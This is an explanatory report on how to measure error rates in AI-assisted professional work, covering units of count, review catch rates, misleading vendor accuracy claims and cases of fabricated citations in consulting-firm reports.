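# Measured error rates in AI-assisted professional work

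## What is the error rate of AI-assisted work?

The error rate of AI-assisted work is the share of its outputs, such as reports, clinical notes, contract summaries or code, that contain a mistake. The AI here is generative, which means that it produces new text in response to a user's typed instruction, called a prompt, often with documents attached. Most of these tools run on a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text from statistical patterns in the large body of writing its developer trained it on. Auditors use them to summarise board minutes and identify risky contracts, lawyers use them to draft briefs, and doctors use them to turn consultations into notes. People who rely on this work need to know how often it is wrong.

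Error rates are harder to measure for a tool that writes prose than for older software, because the tool comes with no list of correct answers to check its output against. A calculator returns the same sum every time, and anyone can check it. A spam filter makes mistakes, but every email either is spam or is not, so its owner can count the mistakes by comparing the filter's labels with the correct ones.

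An AI's answer can differ from an expert's without being wrong, just as several different summaries of one contract can all be good. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared answers by AI models and by experts to questions about research papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5's answers had 67 omissions, but they also included 62 pieces of information that the experts had not mentioned, all of which the papers supported. Counting errors therefore requires a review standard, a written rule that tells reviewers what counts as an error.

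AI-generated text reads just as well when it is wrong. A broken spreadsheet formula usually shows an error code, but an invented clause in a contract summary has the same grammar and assured tone as a real one. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, treats this partly as a training issue. Its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) includes a worked example in which an audit firm reminds staff that its tool tends to sound fluent and confident when it is wrong.

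The same prompt can also produce different outputs. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) put each of 500 questions distilled from real court cases to leading models of the time more than once. The models sometimes changed their answer about which party should win, even at "temperature" zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. The overall success rate across many outputs can be much steadier. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) tested GPT-5 three times on the same 43 software requirements. The number of valid test cases differed between runs for ten of the requirements, but the overall success rate stayed close to 96% each time. However, *PromptResponse* (2026) recounts an experiment by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between supposedly identical runs.

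Finally, the tool can change while its name stays the same. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI put a new version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model into ChatGPT but left the July version running in two other products, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). A firm that records only "GPT-5.6 Sol" cannot tell which version wrote a document. The instructions around the model also matter. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write clinical notes from 25 consultation transcripts under different set-ups. When they added a step that first broke each transcript into a list of facts, serious fabrications and contradictions rose from 4 to 25. An error rate therefore applies to a particular model version, set of instructions and kind of document.

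### Fabrication, distortion and omission

A firm might use AI to summarise 10,000 contracts a year, with 30 statements in each summary. One contract is a lease. It lets the tenant end the lease on six months' notice, but only after the third year, and caps the landlord's liability at £50,000.

It is a fabrication if the summary lists an option to renew and the lease has none. It is a distortion if the summary gives the tenant a right to leave on six months' notice but drops the words about the third year, because the clause exists and the summary misstates it. It is an omission if the summary leaves out the £50,000 cap. Distortions take many forms. For summaries of financial texts, *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists errors including wrong numbers, facts attached to the wrong company, a "not" added or dropped, and missing hedges that make a tentative claim definite. The FRC adds faulty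 reasoning and internal inconsistency. In a contract summary, these mostly lead to statements that the contract does not support, which count as fabrications or distortions.

Sources use the word "hallucination" for different sets of these errors. The FRC uses it only for fabrication. Asgari and colleagues also apply it to notes that contradict the consultation, and *From Tokens to Semantics* extends it to a lost hedge. Few authors apply it to omissions, so a "hallucination rate" can leave out many errors. The GPT-5 answers with 67 omissions contained no fabrications or distortions, so their rate would have been zero. Omissions also take more work to find. A reviewer can test for a fabrication or distortion by checking a statement in the summary against the contract, but has to start from the contract to find what is missing.

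### From statements to documents

The draft error rate is the share of AI outputs that contain a material error before anyone checks them. An error is material if the person responsible for the work would send it back on learning of the error. A tool can decline to answer, so its error rate can be lower than 100% minus its accuracy. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on a test of short factual questions. Their accuracy was similar, at 22% and 24%, but the first was wrong 26% of the time and the second 75%, because the first declined to answer about half the questions.

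The rate also depends on the unit of count, that is, on what it is a share of: statements, citations, documents or cases. Suppose that one statement in 1,000 in the firm's summaries is materially wrong. The firm gets 300,000 statements a year, so 300 of them are wrong. But its clients receive summaries, and a summary with one wrong statement is a faulty summary. If errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one statement makes a mistake in the next neither more nor less likely, each statement has a 0.999 chance of being right and all 30 are right with a chance of 0.999^30, or about 0.970. The share of summaries with at least one error is then

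1 − 0.999^30 ≈ 0.030,

or about 3%, which is 296 summaries a year. The tool is 99.9% accurate by the statement and 97% accurate by the summary, and both figures are true.

When errors are more common, as in clinical notes, the share of documents containing an error can be much higher than the share of sentences containing one. Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences (1.47%) across their full set of 450 notes. The notes averaged 29 sentences, so if the errors had been independent, about 35% of the notes would have contained at least one. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, gives a published range of hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The low end matches the share of sentences found by Asgari and colleagues, which isn't comparable to a share of documents.

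The unit can change even within one study. Asgari and colleagues divided hallucinations by the number of sentences in the notes, but omissions by the much larger number of sentences in the transcripts. The resulting omission rate of 3.45% is a little more than twice the hallucination rate, but each note averaged 3.8 omissions and 0.4 hallucinations, a ratio of nine to one.

Assuming that errors are independent simplifies the calculation, but it is rarely quite accurate. A badly scanned contract can cause ten wrong statements at once, and an unusual contract makes every statement about it harder to get right. The table keeps the firm's total at 300 wrong statements and changes only how they are distributed.

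| How the 300 wrong statements fall | Summaries with an error | Share of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Never two in the same summary | 300 | 3.0% |
| Independently | about 296 | 3.0% |
| All within the hardest 1,000 contracts, at random among them | about 260 | 2.6% |
| Always three to a summary | 100 | 1.0% |
| Whole summaries wrong, all 30 statements | 10 | 0.1% |

In every row, the share of faulty summaries is the average number of wrong statements per summary, here 0.03, divided by the average number in a summary that has any. Clustering therefore lowers the share of faulty summaries but raises the average number of errors in each, and the 3% from the independence formula is close to the highest share possible at this rate of wrong statements. In the third row, the firm's overall figure barely changes, but one in four summaries of hard contracts is faulty, so the average is of little use to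 a client who sends only hard contracts.

Errors can also cluster across documents. If the AI misreads a standard clause that appears in 200 leases from one landlord, it can produce 200 summaries with one error each, and all of them count as faulty even though they share a single misreading. Similarly, in the study of cancer papers, a smaller model, GPT-5 Nano, produced seven fabrications or distortions from four distinct mistakes, some of them repeated across related questions. In the clinical study, the set-up with the added fact-listing step produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, more than two per note, while the average across all set-ups was less than 0.5 per note.

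The same improvement in a model can look large when errors are counted by claim and small when they are counted by response. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.4's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than those of GPT-5.2, but its full responses were only 18% less likely to contain any error. Longer answers could produce this gap, since each extra claim is another chance to be wrong. Clustered errors could also produce it, because an answer with three errors is still wrong after one is removed. For the next model, GPT-5.5, the newsletter writer karozieminski reports gains of about 23% by claim and 3% by response, and attributes the difference to longer answers containing more facts. A firm that switched to GPT-5.5 because of the 23% figure would have to correct almost as many documents as before.

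### What checking removes

Most professional work passes under somebody's eyes before it goes out. The catch rate is the share of erroneous drafts whose error a checker finds, whether the checker is a person or another program. The escaped error rate is the share of finished outputs that still contain a material error after checking, when a client, court or patient relies on them. The two connect simply:

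escaped error rate = draft error rate × (1 − catch rate).

If the firm's reviewers catch 60% of the 296 faulty summaries, 178 go back for correction and 118 reach clients. The escaped error rate is then 3% × 0.4, or 1.2%. The 60% is invented for this example, and the real catch rate has to be measured.

The formula holds only if every caught error is fixed without introducing a new one. Both rates must also be in the same unit. A reviewer who finds one of two errors in a summary has caught half the errors, but the client still receives a faulty summary. For the formula, a draft therefore counts as caught only if no material error remains in it.

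If nobody checks the AI's output, the catch rate is zero, so the escaped error rate equals the draft error rate. Another of the FRC's worked examples is a tool that picks out risky contracts for auditors to test. The audit team does not review the tool's decision on each contract, so the FRC treats the tool's performance in testing as a good proxy for its performance in use. The web version of the FRC's guidance is also unchecked. An AI tool converted it from a PDF, and a notice at the top gives no error rate but warns that no human has verified the result and that it may contain errors or omissions.

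Checkers also wrongly flag some sound outputs, and the share of sound outputs they flag is the false alarm rate. This rate is not part of the formula above, but false alarms waste time, and because most drafts are sound, even a low rate produces many of them. At a rate of 5%, the firm's reviewers would flag 485 good summaries a year, along with 178 bad ones.

### Why severity belongs beside frequency

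In all these rates, a wrong postcode counts the same as a missing liability cap if the firm would send both back, even though their consequences are very different. The FRC therefore asks audit firms to use their professional judgement to set the level of deficiencies they can tolerate, "both in terms of their quantity and individual significance".

Asgari and colleagues classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. By that definition, 44% of hallucinations and 17% of omissions were major. They conclude that hallucinations are more likely to do harm, which is right for any single error, but omissions were so much more common that the 450 notes contained 286 major omissions and only 84 major hallucinations. Measuring severity can also make a high error count less alarming. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department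 encounter summaries*, a study of 100 hospital visits, found both hallucinations and clinically relevant omissions in AI-written summaries, but individual errors had, on average, a low potential for harm.

Published error rates can differ in both the unit they count and the severity of the errors they include. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of results for several models, reports that 4.5% of claims by the model gpt-5-thinking were incorrect and that 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. These figures are close only by coincidence. Responses contained between seven and eight claims on average, so if errors were independent, about 29% of responses would have had at least one. The 4.8% figure is lower than that because it excludes minor errors, and perhaps also because errors tend to occur in the same responses, but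 the chart does not separate the two effects.

Catch rates also need to account for the severity of errors. Suppose 30 of the firm's 296 faulty summaries misstate or leave out something that could cost a client a great deal of money, and the other 266 contain lesser errors. If reviewers catch 90% of the summaries with lesser errors and none of the costly ones, their catch rate is 81%, but all 30 of the costly summaries go out to clients.

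## What does a claim to use AI, or a vendor's accuracy figure, tell you about reliability?

An organisation that cannot give an error rate for its AI-assisted work often offers other evidence. It may say that it has adopted AI, that thousands of its staff hold licences, that the tool saves each of them three hours a week, or that they like using it. It may also cite the vendor's accuracy figure or the model's score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks).

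To calculate an error rate, reviewers need to count the outputs they examined and the errors they found under a review standard. The rate applies to an organisation's work only if those outputs resemble that work. The table ranks the usual kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest by how closely they meet these requirements.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of adoption | Somebody there uses a tool described as AI | How much, for what, and how well |
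| Licence and usage counts | How many people use the tool, and how often | Whether the outputs are right |
| Hours saved | Whether the work goes faster | Whether the time came out of checking |
| User satisfaction | Whether users find the tool helpful | Errors that users do not notice |
| Benchmark score | How a model did on fixed tasks under one marking scheme | How it does on other tasks, or under a stricter standard |
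| Vendor's accuracy figure | How the product did in the vendor's test | What the vendor counted, on which documents, and with how much human help |
| Measured rate on the organisation's own work | The share of its own outputs in which reviewers found an error | Errors the reviewers missed, and how the next version will do |

Either a benchmark score or a vendor's figure can be the better evidence of reliability. A vendor tests the actual product, often on the customer's kind of task, but it also chooses the test and profits from a good result. A well-documented benchmark is better evidence than a percentage in a brochure that doesn't explain how it was measured.

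### Adoption and usage

A company can truthfully say it uses AI even when very little of its work depends on AI. *More than just plug and play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 70% of firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia reported using AI, though most executives used it for less than two hours a week.

A claim to use AI can also be false. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, after finding that both had advertised AI capabilities they did not have. According to *The First Real Test*, a review of such cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, Delphia paid a penalty of $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

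Adoption might still be indirect evidence of reliability if careful firms are the ones that adopt. A study by Coyle and her co-authors for the Bennett School of Public Policy in Cambridge gives this idea some support. They compared the management practices of 1,292 British firms in 2020 with the same firms' use of AI in 2023. Firms that tracked more key performance indicators (KPIs) were more likely to have adopted AI, as were firms with clearer targets, even after the researchers allowed for size, industry, age, region and productivity. Neither practice significantly predicted the use of robots, specialised software or specialised equipment.

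The link between AI adoption and good management is too weak to infer that a firm is well managed from its use of AI. On a management score from 0 to 1, adopters averaged 0.610 and non-adopters 0.586. Scores within each group varied much more than this gap of 0.024, with a standard deviation of about 0.16. A firm can also track its sales and deliveries closely without counting its AI's errors, and Coyle and colleagues did not study accuracy.

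The FRC's *Thematic Review* (June 2025) found "no formal monitoring" to quantify how automated tools affected audit quality at six large firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC). The firms did track how many audit teams used the more popular tools, typically for licensing purposes, and one reported usage against targets. The regulator examined how the firms approve and monitor these tools, requesting documents in April 2024 and meeting each firm that summer.

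Most of these tools were not generative. Many were programs for analyzing data such as revenue and journal entries (the individual records in a company's books), and some used machine learning to pick out unusual transactions. The firms had begun to deploy generative AI, but only in chatbots and similar aids that fell outside the review. The finding shows that well-resourced firms counted users without measuring quality, even for tools whose output is easier to check than prose. It is not evidence that generative tools made errors or that audits got worse.

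All six firms tested tools before releasing them, for instance by comparing a tool's output with the expected output. Such tests are evidence of reliability, but they become outdated. Some older tools had never gone through formal approval. Most firms repeated the approval only when a tool changed, and they generally relied on the person in charge of the tool to notice the change. Only one firm set a maximum interval between approvals, of three years. Relying on someone to notice changes would be a poor safeguard for a generative tool, because its supplier can replace the model without changing the tool's name. The FRC warns that the firms' practices may have changed since 2024, and its 2026 guidance covers generative tools directly.

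Usage figures can provide the denominator of an error rate. In the contracts example, the firm's log shows that the AI wrote 10,000 summaries, but the number of faulty summaries has to come from another source.

### Hours saved, satisfaction and trust

Reported hours saved can rise because checking has got worse. Suppose the firm's reviewers spend 15 minutes on each summary and catch 60% of the faulty ones, so that 118 faulty summaries reach clients each year. If the firm drops the review, that number rises to 296, but a report on hours saved would show only that the firm saved another 2,500 hours a year.

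User satisfaction has a similar weakness, because users can complain only about errors they notice. Macabacus, which sells software to finance teams, surveyed its own users in 2026. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports that 43% of analysts and associates said AI had made them more confident in their financial models and presentations, compared with 29% of vice presidents, directors and managing directors. Senior staff may see more of the mistakes because they do more of the reviewing, but they may also just be warier of new tools.

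Several other surveys in 2026 asked about trust, and two also asked about errors that had reached people outside the company. The larger of the two is Workiva's *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026). Workiva, which sells financial reporting software, polled 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals, including 847 top-level executives, across North America, Latin America, Europe and the Asia Pacific region. Among the executives, 84% were at least somewhat confident in the accuracy of AI output that no human had reviewed. Yet 26% said internal audits had found AI errors that had already reached outsiders or the board, and only 11% thought their company's data was good enough for AI. Of the 367 institutional investors Workiva also polled, 89% were concerned about AI accuracy in company disclosures, and according to FM magazine's *AI errors and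 poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny*, 47% actively look for AI errors in them.

The figure was much higher in a Macabacus survey, where 62% of respondents believed that an AI-generated error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. Of those, 46% answered "probably, but no one noticed". Only 23% of firms had what Macabacus calls comprehensive guardrails, meaning approved tools, accuracy checks, brand compliance and a structured review. Macabacus has 75,000 users, but Randall does not say how many people answered the survey. His headline also overstates the result, because the respondents were individuals reporting a belief, several could work at the same firm, and some of the errors may have reached only a manager.

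Both companies sell products that promise more control over AI-assisted documents, so alarming results suit them. But even a perfectly neutral survey with these questions could not produce an error rate, because whether any error has escaped depends heavily on how much work an organisation produces. Suppose a very careful firm lets through one faulty summary in 10,000. Over 10,000 summaries, the chance that at least one goes out is

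1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.63.

A firm that lets through 118 errors a year has almost certainly sent one out. Both would probably have to answer yes. A firm that answers no may never have looked for errors. Workiva asked about errors that internal audits had detected, so a company with thorough auditors was more likely to say yes than one that made the same mistakes but audited carelessly.

Trust also depends on things other than accuracy. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) summarises a survey of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries, commissioned by the software company SAS. Nearly 90% said that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) play a part in their organisation's decisions, but only 66% said they trusted them. When respondents overrode an AI's decision, their top reason was inadequate explanation, which they gave more than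 twice as often as wrong output. A tool that produced more persuasive explanations might therefore gain more trust without making fewer errors.

### Benchmark scores

A benchmark score is based on a count of right and wrong answers, so it is the first kind of evidence in the ranking that measures errors. But the result is hard to apply to other work. Programming provides the best evidence on this, because benchmark designers can test code automatically and then compare the results with the judgement of the people who would have to maintain it.

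SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and an automated grader tests whether an AI's fix works. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined whether projects would accept fixes that passed the grader. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program, and merging it into main makes it part of the official version.) Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, without being told who or what had written them.

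The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had originally accepted. They approved only 68% of these, which shows how much reviewers' opinions vary. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this human baseline, so a 34% rate became 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the automated pass rate, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests.

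Some of the rejected changes failed to solve the problem or broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The automated tests checked only part of what the maintainers required. Similarly, a contract summary could pass an automated test of every name and date but leave out the cap on liability.

The study does not give an error rate for today's coding tools. Its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and each model had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. Automated graders can also be too strict. METR found one problem out of 27 where the grader had rejected a valid fix. According to Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI reported in February 2026 that many of the tests it audited rejected correct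 solutions, and that models had seen some of the problems in training.

Newer benchmarks use stricter marking. *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark that the coding company Cognition developed with more than 20 maintainers. An AI's change passes only if it meets every criterion that a maintainer would insist on. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists correct behaviour, no damage to existing functions, clean style and respect for the project's conventions among these criteria. Cognition reports that its benchmark passes bad solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark. It released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in Anthropic's comparison the following month, at 49.1%.

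Cognition picks hard problems on purpose, so a score of 49.1% does not mean that half of a company's AI-written code will be unusable. A team that mostly makes small, routine changes could see much better results. The original version reported both a pass rate and a score, so a reader has to know which of the two a headline figure is. Lenient marking raises a tool's result and hard tasks lower it, and a buyer who sees only the final number cannot tell which effect is larger.

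METR's time horizons are even easier to misread. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI is predicted to complete with a given reliability. The best-known version sets that reliability at 50%. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours, from about an hour in March 2025. That is a very large advance, but a model with a 27-hour horizon still fails about half the tasks of that length. METR also publishes 80% horizons, but few law firms would accept unchecked drafts from a model that fails one time in five.

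The contracts firm cannot work out its own error rate from a time horizon. If a lawyer needs an hour to summarise a contract, a 27-hour horizon suggests that the model succeeds at most one-hour tasks of the kind METR uses. It does not show whether the model fails at 1% of them or 10%, which at 10,000 contracts a year would mean 100 failures or 1,000. METR's tasks are also mostly about software. In January, METR (2026) noted that horizons were fairly similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at its screen, partly because the models perceived images poorly. It put the uncertainty in its estimates at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for the best models of the time.

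### Vendors' accuracy figures

Suppose the vendor of the firm's tool advertises "99.9% accuracy". The number of faulty summaries this implies depends on how the vendor calculated the figure.

| How the vendor got 99.9% | Faulty summaries among the firm's 10,000 |
|---|---|
| It counted whole summaries | 10 |
| It counted statements | about 296 |
| It counted statements after its own staff had corrected 60% of the wrong ones, but the firm receives uncorrected drafts | about 720 |
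| It counted statements in simple contracts, but the firm's contracts produce five times as many errors | about 1,400 |

The last three rows assume 30 statements per summary and independent errors. In the third row, the 0.1% of statements that are still wrong are the 40% of errors that the vendor's staff missed, so 0.25% of statements were originally wrong, and about 7.2% of summaries (1 − 0.9975^30) contained at least one error. In the fourth row, 0.5% of statements are wrong, so about 14% of summaries (1 − 0.995^30) contain at least one error. Omissions would add to these rates. The same advertisement is therefore compatible with anywhere from 10 to 1,400 faulty summaries a year. Regulators and researchers have found real examples of most of these gaps.

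Workado, a US company, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as more than 98% accurate. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US law on deceptive advertising, alleged that the figure did not apply to its customers' documents. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the tool's underlying model was trained to classify only academic writing accurately, but customers submitted marketing copy. In tests, the model correctly classified about 53% of AI-generated text from outside academia, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Detectors are easy to test, so Workado could have measured its tool's accuracy on marketing copy.

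Workado settled, and Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* dates the final order to 28 August 2025. According to the FTC, the order bars the company from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them, and requires it to keep that evidence. The order does not set a minimum accuracy for the detectors.

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells a tool that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* also lists a claimed "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, which is the same figure as a percentage. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement and said an investigation had found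 the figures "likely inaccurate". Pieces denied this and any other wrongdoing. It paid no penalty but agreed to explain more clearly how it describes its tools' performance.

The settlement did not determine whether the figure was wrong, but a hospital could not have used it without knowing whether the rate was per summary or per statement, and what "severe" meant. Pieces had announced that its tool had written more than 5.4 million summaries. At 1 per 100,000 summaries, 54 of them would contain a severe hallucination. At 1 per 100,000 statements, with 30 statements in each summary, there would be 1,620 severe hallucinations. Asgari and colleagues found the equivalent of about 650 major hallucinations per 100,000 sentences of clinical notes. They used a different tool on a different task, and some of their set-ups were deliberately experimental, so this does not refute the claim. The gap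 is still large enough to need an explanation, and differences in the definition of "severe" could account for much of it.

Rates this low are also hard to demonstrate. If the true rate were 1 per 100,000, someone who checked 100,000 outputs would still have a 37% chance of finding no severe error.

The word "hallucination" caused a similar problem in law. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford, 2024) tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. These tools search a database of real legal documents before writing an answer, and vendors had claimed that this avoided or even eliminated hallucinations. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it. By that definition, the tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time on more than 200 questions. LexisNexis's promise of "hallucination-free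 linked legal citations" was narrower, because a link can lead to a real case that does not support the sentence it is attached to.

Those percentages are out of date, because the vendors have replaced the versions the researchers tested and newer tests exist. Even at the time, they did not represent everyday legal work, because some questions contained a false premise to test whether the tool would answer as if it were true. But they did show that the vendors had advertised more than their products could do.

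Some vendors' accuracy figures include work done by people. Presto Automation, which sold a system for taking drive-through orders, told investors that its "non-intervention" rate was above 95%. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) found that this rate counted only interventions by restaurant staff. Workers elsewhere, mostly in the Philippines and India, entered every order in the first version of Presto's own system and about 70% of orders in a later one. One executive told another in writing that with humans in the loop, accuracy was "not a major concern". For some other restaurants, Presto used another company's technology and passed on that company's figures without independently verifying them. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings.

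Having people correct an AI's work is fine, but an error rate measured after correction is an escaped error rate. Customers who buy the tool and the human checkers together can rely on that rate, but those who buy only the tool need the draft error rate, which may be much higher.

The SEC made a more serious accusation against Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, in April 2025. According to the SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025), he raised over $42 million after telling investors that AI completed purchases without human involvement, although contract workers entered many orders by hand. Quinn Emanuel reports that he claimed a success rate of 93% to 97%. In parallel criminal charges, prosecutors put the true automation rate at "effectively zero". The Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged in Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* alleges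 that the company had a dashboard showing this rate and that Saniger restricted access to it. Saniger has pleaded not guilty, and in mid-2026 both cases were still at an early stage.

A figure may also have no test behind it. Kubient, an advertising technology company, told investors that its AI had prevented about 300% more advertising fraud than competing products. According to Quinn Emanuel's description of the SEC's complaint, the company had analysed no actual data. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty in a related criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

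### A rate measured on the organisation's own work

To find out how its vendor arrived at 99.9%, the contracts firm can draw 300 of its own summaries at random and have reviewers compare each one with the contract. If the vendor counted whole summaries, the reviewers should find at most one faulty summary. They should find about nine if it counted statements, about 22 if its staff corrected the test outputs, and about 42 if it tested the tool on simpler contracts. These numbers differ enough that even a small sample would rule out most of the possibilities.

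Such a rate is the strongest evidence in the ranking because the documents, instructions and review standard are all the firm's own. The true error rate is probably somewhat higher, because reviewers will miss some errors. The measured rate also goes out of date when the vendor changes the model or the firm takes on a new kind of contract.

The firm's clients are in a weaker position because, to them, "we measured it, and 97% of our summaries are correct" is a vendor's accuracy figure. A client who sends only complicated leases would need to ask the firm what it counted as an error, which contracts it sampled, and whether it measured the drafts or the summaries that went out after review.

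## How does adoption without measurement go wrong?

An organisation that does not measure its own errors may first hear about them from an outsider. In 2025 and 2026, outsiders found false citations or claims in reports by Deloitte, KPMG, PwC and Accenture, large consulting firms that sell advice on AI. The firms have admitted much less than their critics allege, and the most active critic sells a tool for finding such errors.

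### Four consulting firms

In July 2025 the Australian government published a report on its welfare system that Deloitte had written for about US$290,000. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited one of his colleagues, a law professor, with a book that does not exist. According to Fortune (2025), the Australian Financial Review reported the errors in late August, and Deloitte replaced the report with a version dated 26 September. Paoli (2025) writes in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* that the original also cited non-existent academic papers and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. In the new version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used Azure OpenAI, a generative AI service, but wrote that the changes did not affect its findings or recommendations. It refunded A$98,000, according to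 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations. GPTZero later checked the report's 141 citations and classed 19 as hallucinated.

In November 2025 The Independent, a Canadian news outlet, found similar errors in a 526-page Deloitte report on health care staffing. Newfoundland and Labrador had paid nearly $1.6 million for the report and released it in May. The Independent alleged that Deloitte had used made-up papers in its cost-effectiveness analyses and had credited real researchers with work they never did. Deloitte Canada told Fortune that it had not used AI to write the report, only "selectively" to support a small number of citations. It promised to correct those citations and stood by its recommendations. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because if a conclusion rests on an invented paper, correcting the citation leaves the conclusion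 unsupported unless there is other evidence for it.

KPMG's *Total Experience*, published in October 2025, described how companies and public bodies around the world were using AI agents. Constantin (2026), in *KPMG pulled its AI report*, writes that UBS, the UK's National Health Service (NHS), Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London all told the Financial Times (FT) that the descriptions of their AI were wrong. KPMG withdrew the report in June 2026 and began an investigation.

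GPTZero, which had found the errors, judged only five of the 45 citations accurate in *Chasing the Hallucinations*. Another 28 pointed to real sources but had altered titles, authors or dates, and 12 were too vague to trace. The investigators then checked whether the 33 traceable sources supported KPMG's claims. Twelve did, seven did partly and 14 did not. Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its claim. In one case, KPMG wrote that NHS Greater Manchester used AI agents for tasks such as triaging patients, but its source was a press release about a tool for lung cancer, as Futurism's *Insulting Firm* explains.

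GPTZero thinks that someone asked an AI research tool for examples of AI agents and that the tool exaggerated what ordinary sources said in order to supply them. It also "suspects" that nobody at KPMG checked the result. GPTZero inferred both from the text. The organisations' denials are better evidence that the claims were false, because the organisations know what AI they use, but the denials do not show how the claims got into the report.

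In July 2026 GPTZero examined four reports by PwC Middle East, which The Irish Times' *PwC published 'thought leadership' reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026) describes as designed to win consulting work. The PwC article in GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* series found only four citations that met its definition of a hallucination. Most of the problems it describes involve real sources that do not support PwC's claims. PwC wrote that public bodies in Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the US and Australia used "Citizen Pulse", its own method for analysing feedback from citizens, but none of the cited sources mentioned it. GPTZero found signs that PwC Australia had run surveys under that name, so the Australian claim may be exaggerated rather than invented. In another report, PwC wrote that China had 13 million public charging points for electric cars, but the figure in the source it cited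 was 3.58 million.

One web address in the PwC reports had a tag indicating it came from ChatGPT. This is good evidence that someone used ChatGPT to find a source, but not that ChatGPT wrote the report. PwC told the FT it was updating "a limited number of supporting citations". It did not explain how the errors got in, according to The Decoder's *PwC has allegedly published AI-generated reports containing false or fabricated sources*.

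Accenture denies that AI caused its citation errors. In November 2026 GPTZero reported that it had flagged 15 of 89 citations in a 2025 paper on agricultural policy by Accenture's African arm and IE University. *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (Tech Times UK, 2026) gives a higher number in its headline because it adds 16 citations from two papers that Accenture researchers had posted but that were not official publications. According to the article, GPTZero also flags real works with a wrong title, date or author, so the 31 are not all inventions. Accenture told the FT that its review had found "human error" and "no evidence" of AI hallucinations, and that it would correct and republish the agricultural paper. It declined to explain how it reached this conclusion. GPTZero acknowledges that its tools cannot prove that a language model was involved.

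Accenture and IE University wrote that AI had raised the accuracy of detecting a cocoa disease in Colombia and Ecuador to 99.1%, but GPTZero found that the study they cited was about cocoa in Africa. A reader who relied on that figure would be misled whether a person or an AI made the mistake. The cause does matter for preventing such mistakes, because a firm that blames human error has no reason to change how it uses AI.

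GPTZero's counts also depend on its review standard. It called 40 of KPMG's 45 citation titles fake (89%), but classed only 16 citations as definite hallucinations (36%) because it applied a stricter definition than it uses for academic papers. In a 2025 report by EY Canada, it found that 16 of 27 citations (59%) led to non-existent sources, according to Raconteur. EY withdrew that report, according to eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports*. GPTZero says that its software misses about one flawed citation in 100 and wrongly flags sound ones more often than that. Its staff check the flagged citations by hand, and the FT verified the findings on KPMG and PwC.

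### How errors get past a firm

The consulting firms have said little about how their errors reached publication, so any account of the causes is partly inference. Court cases provide better evidence because judges question the lawyers responsible and publish their findings.

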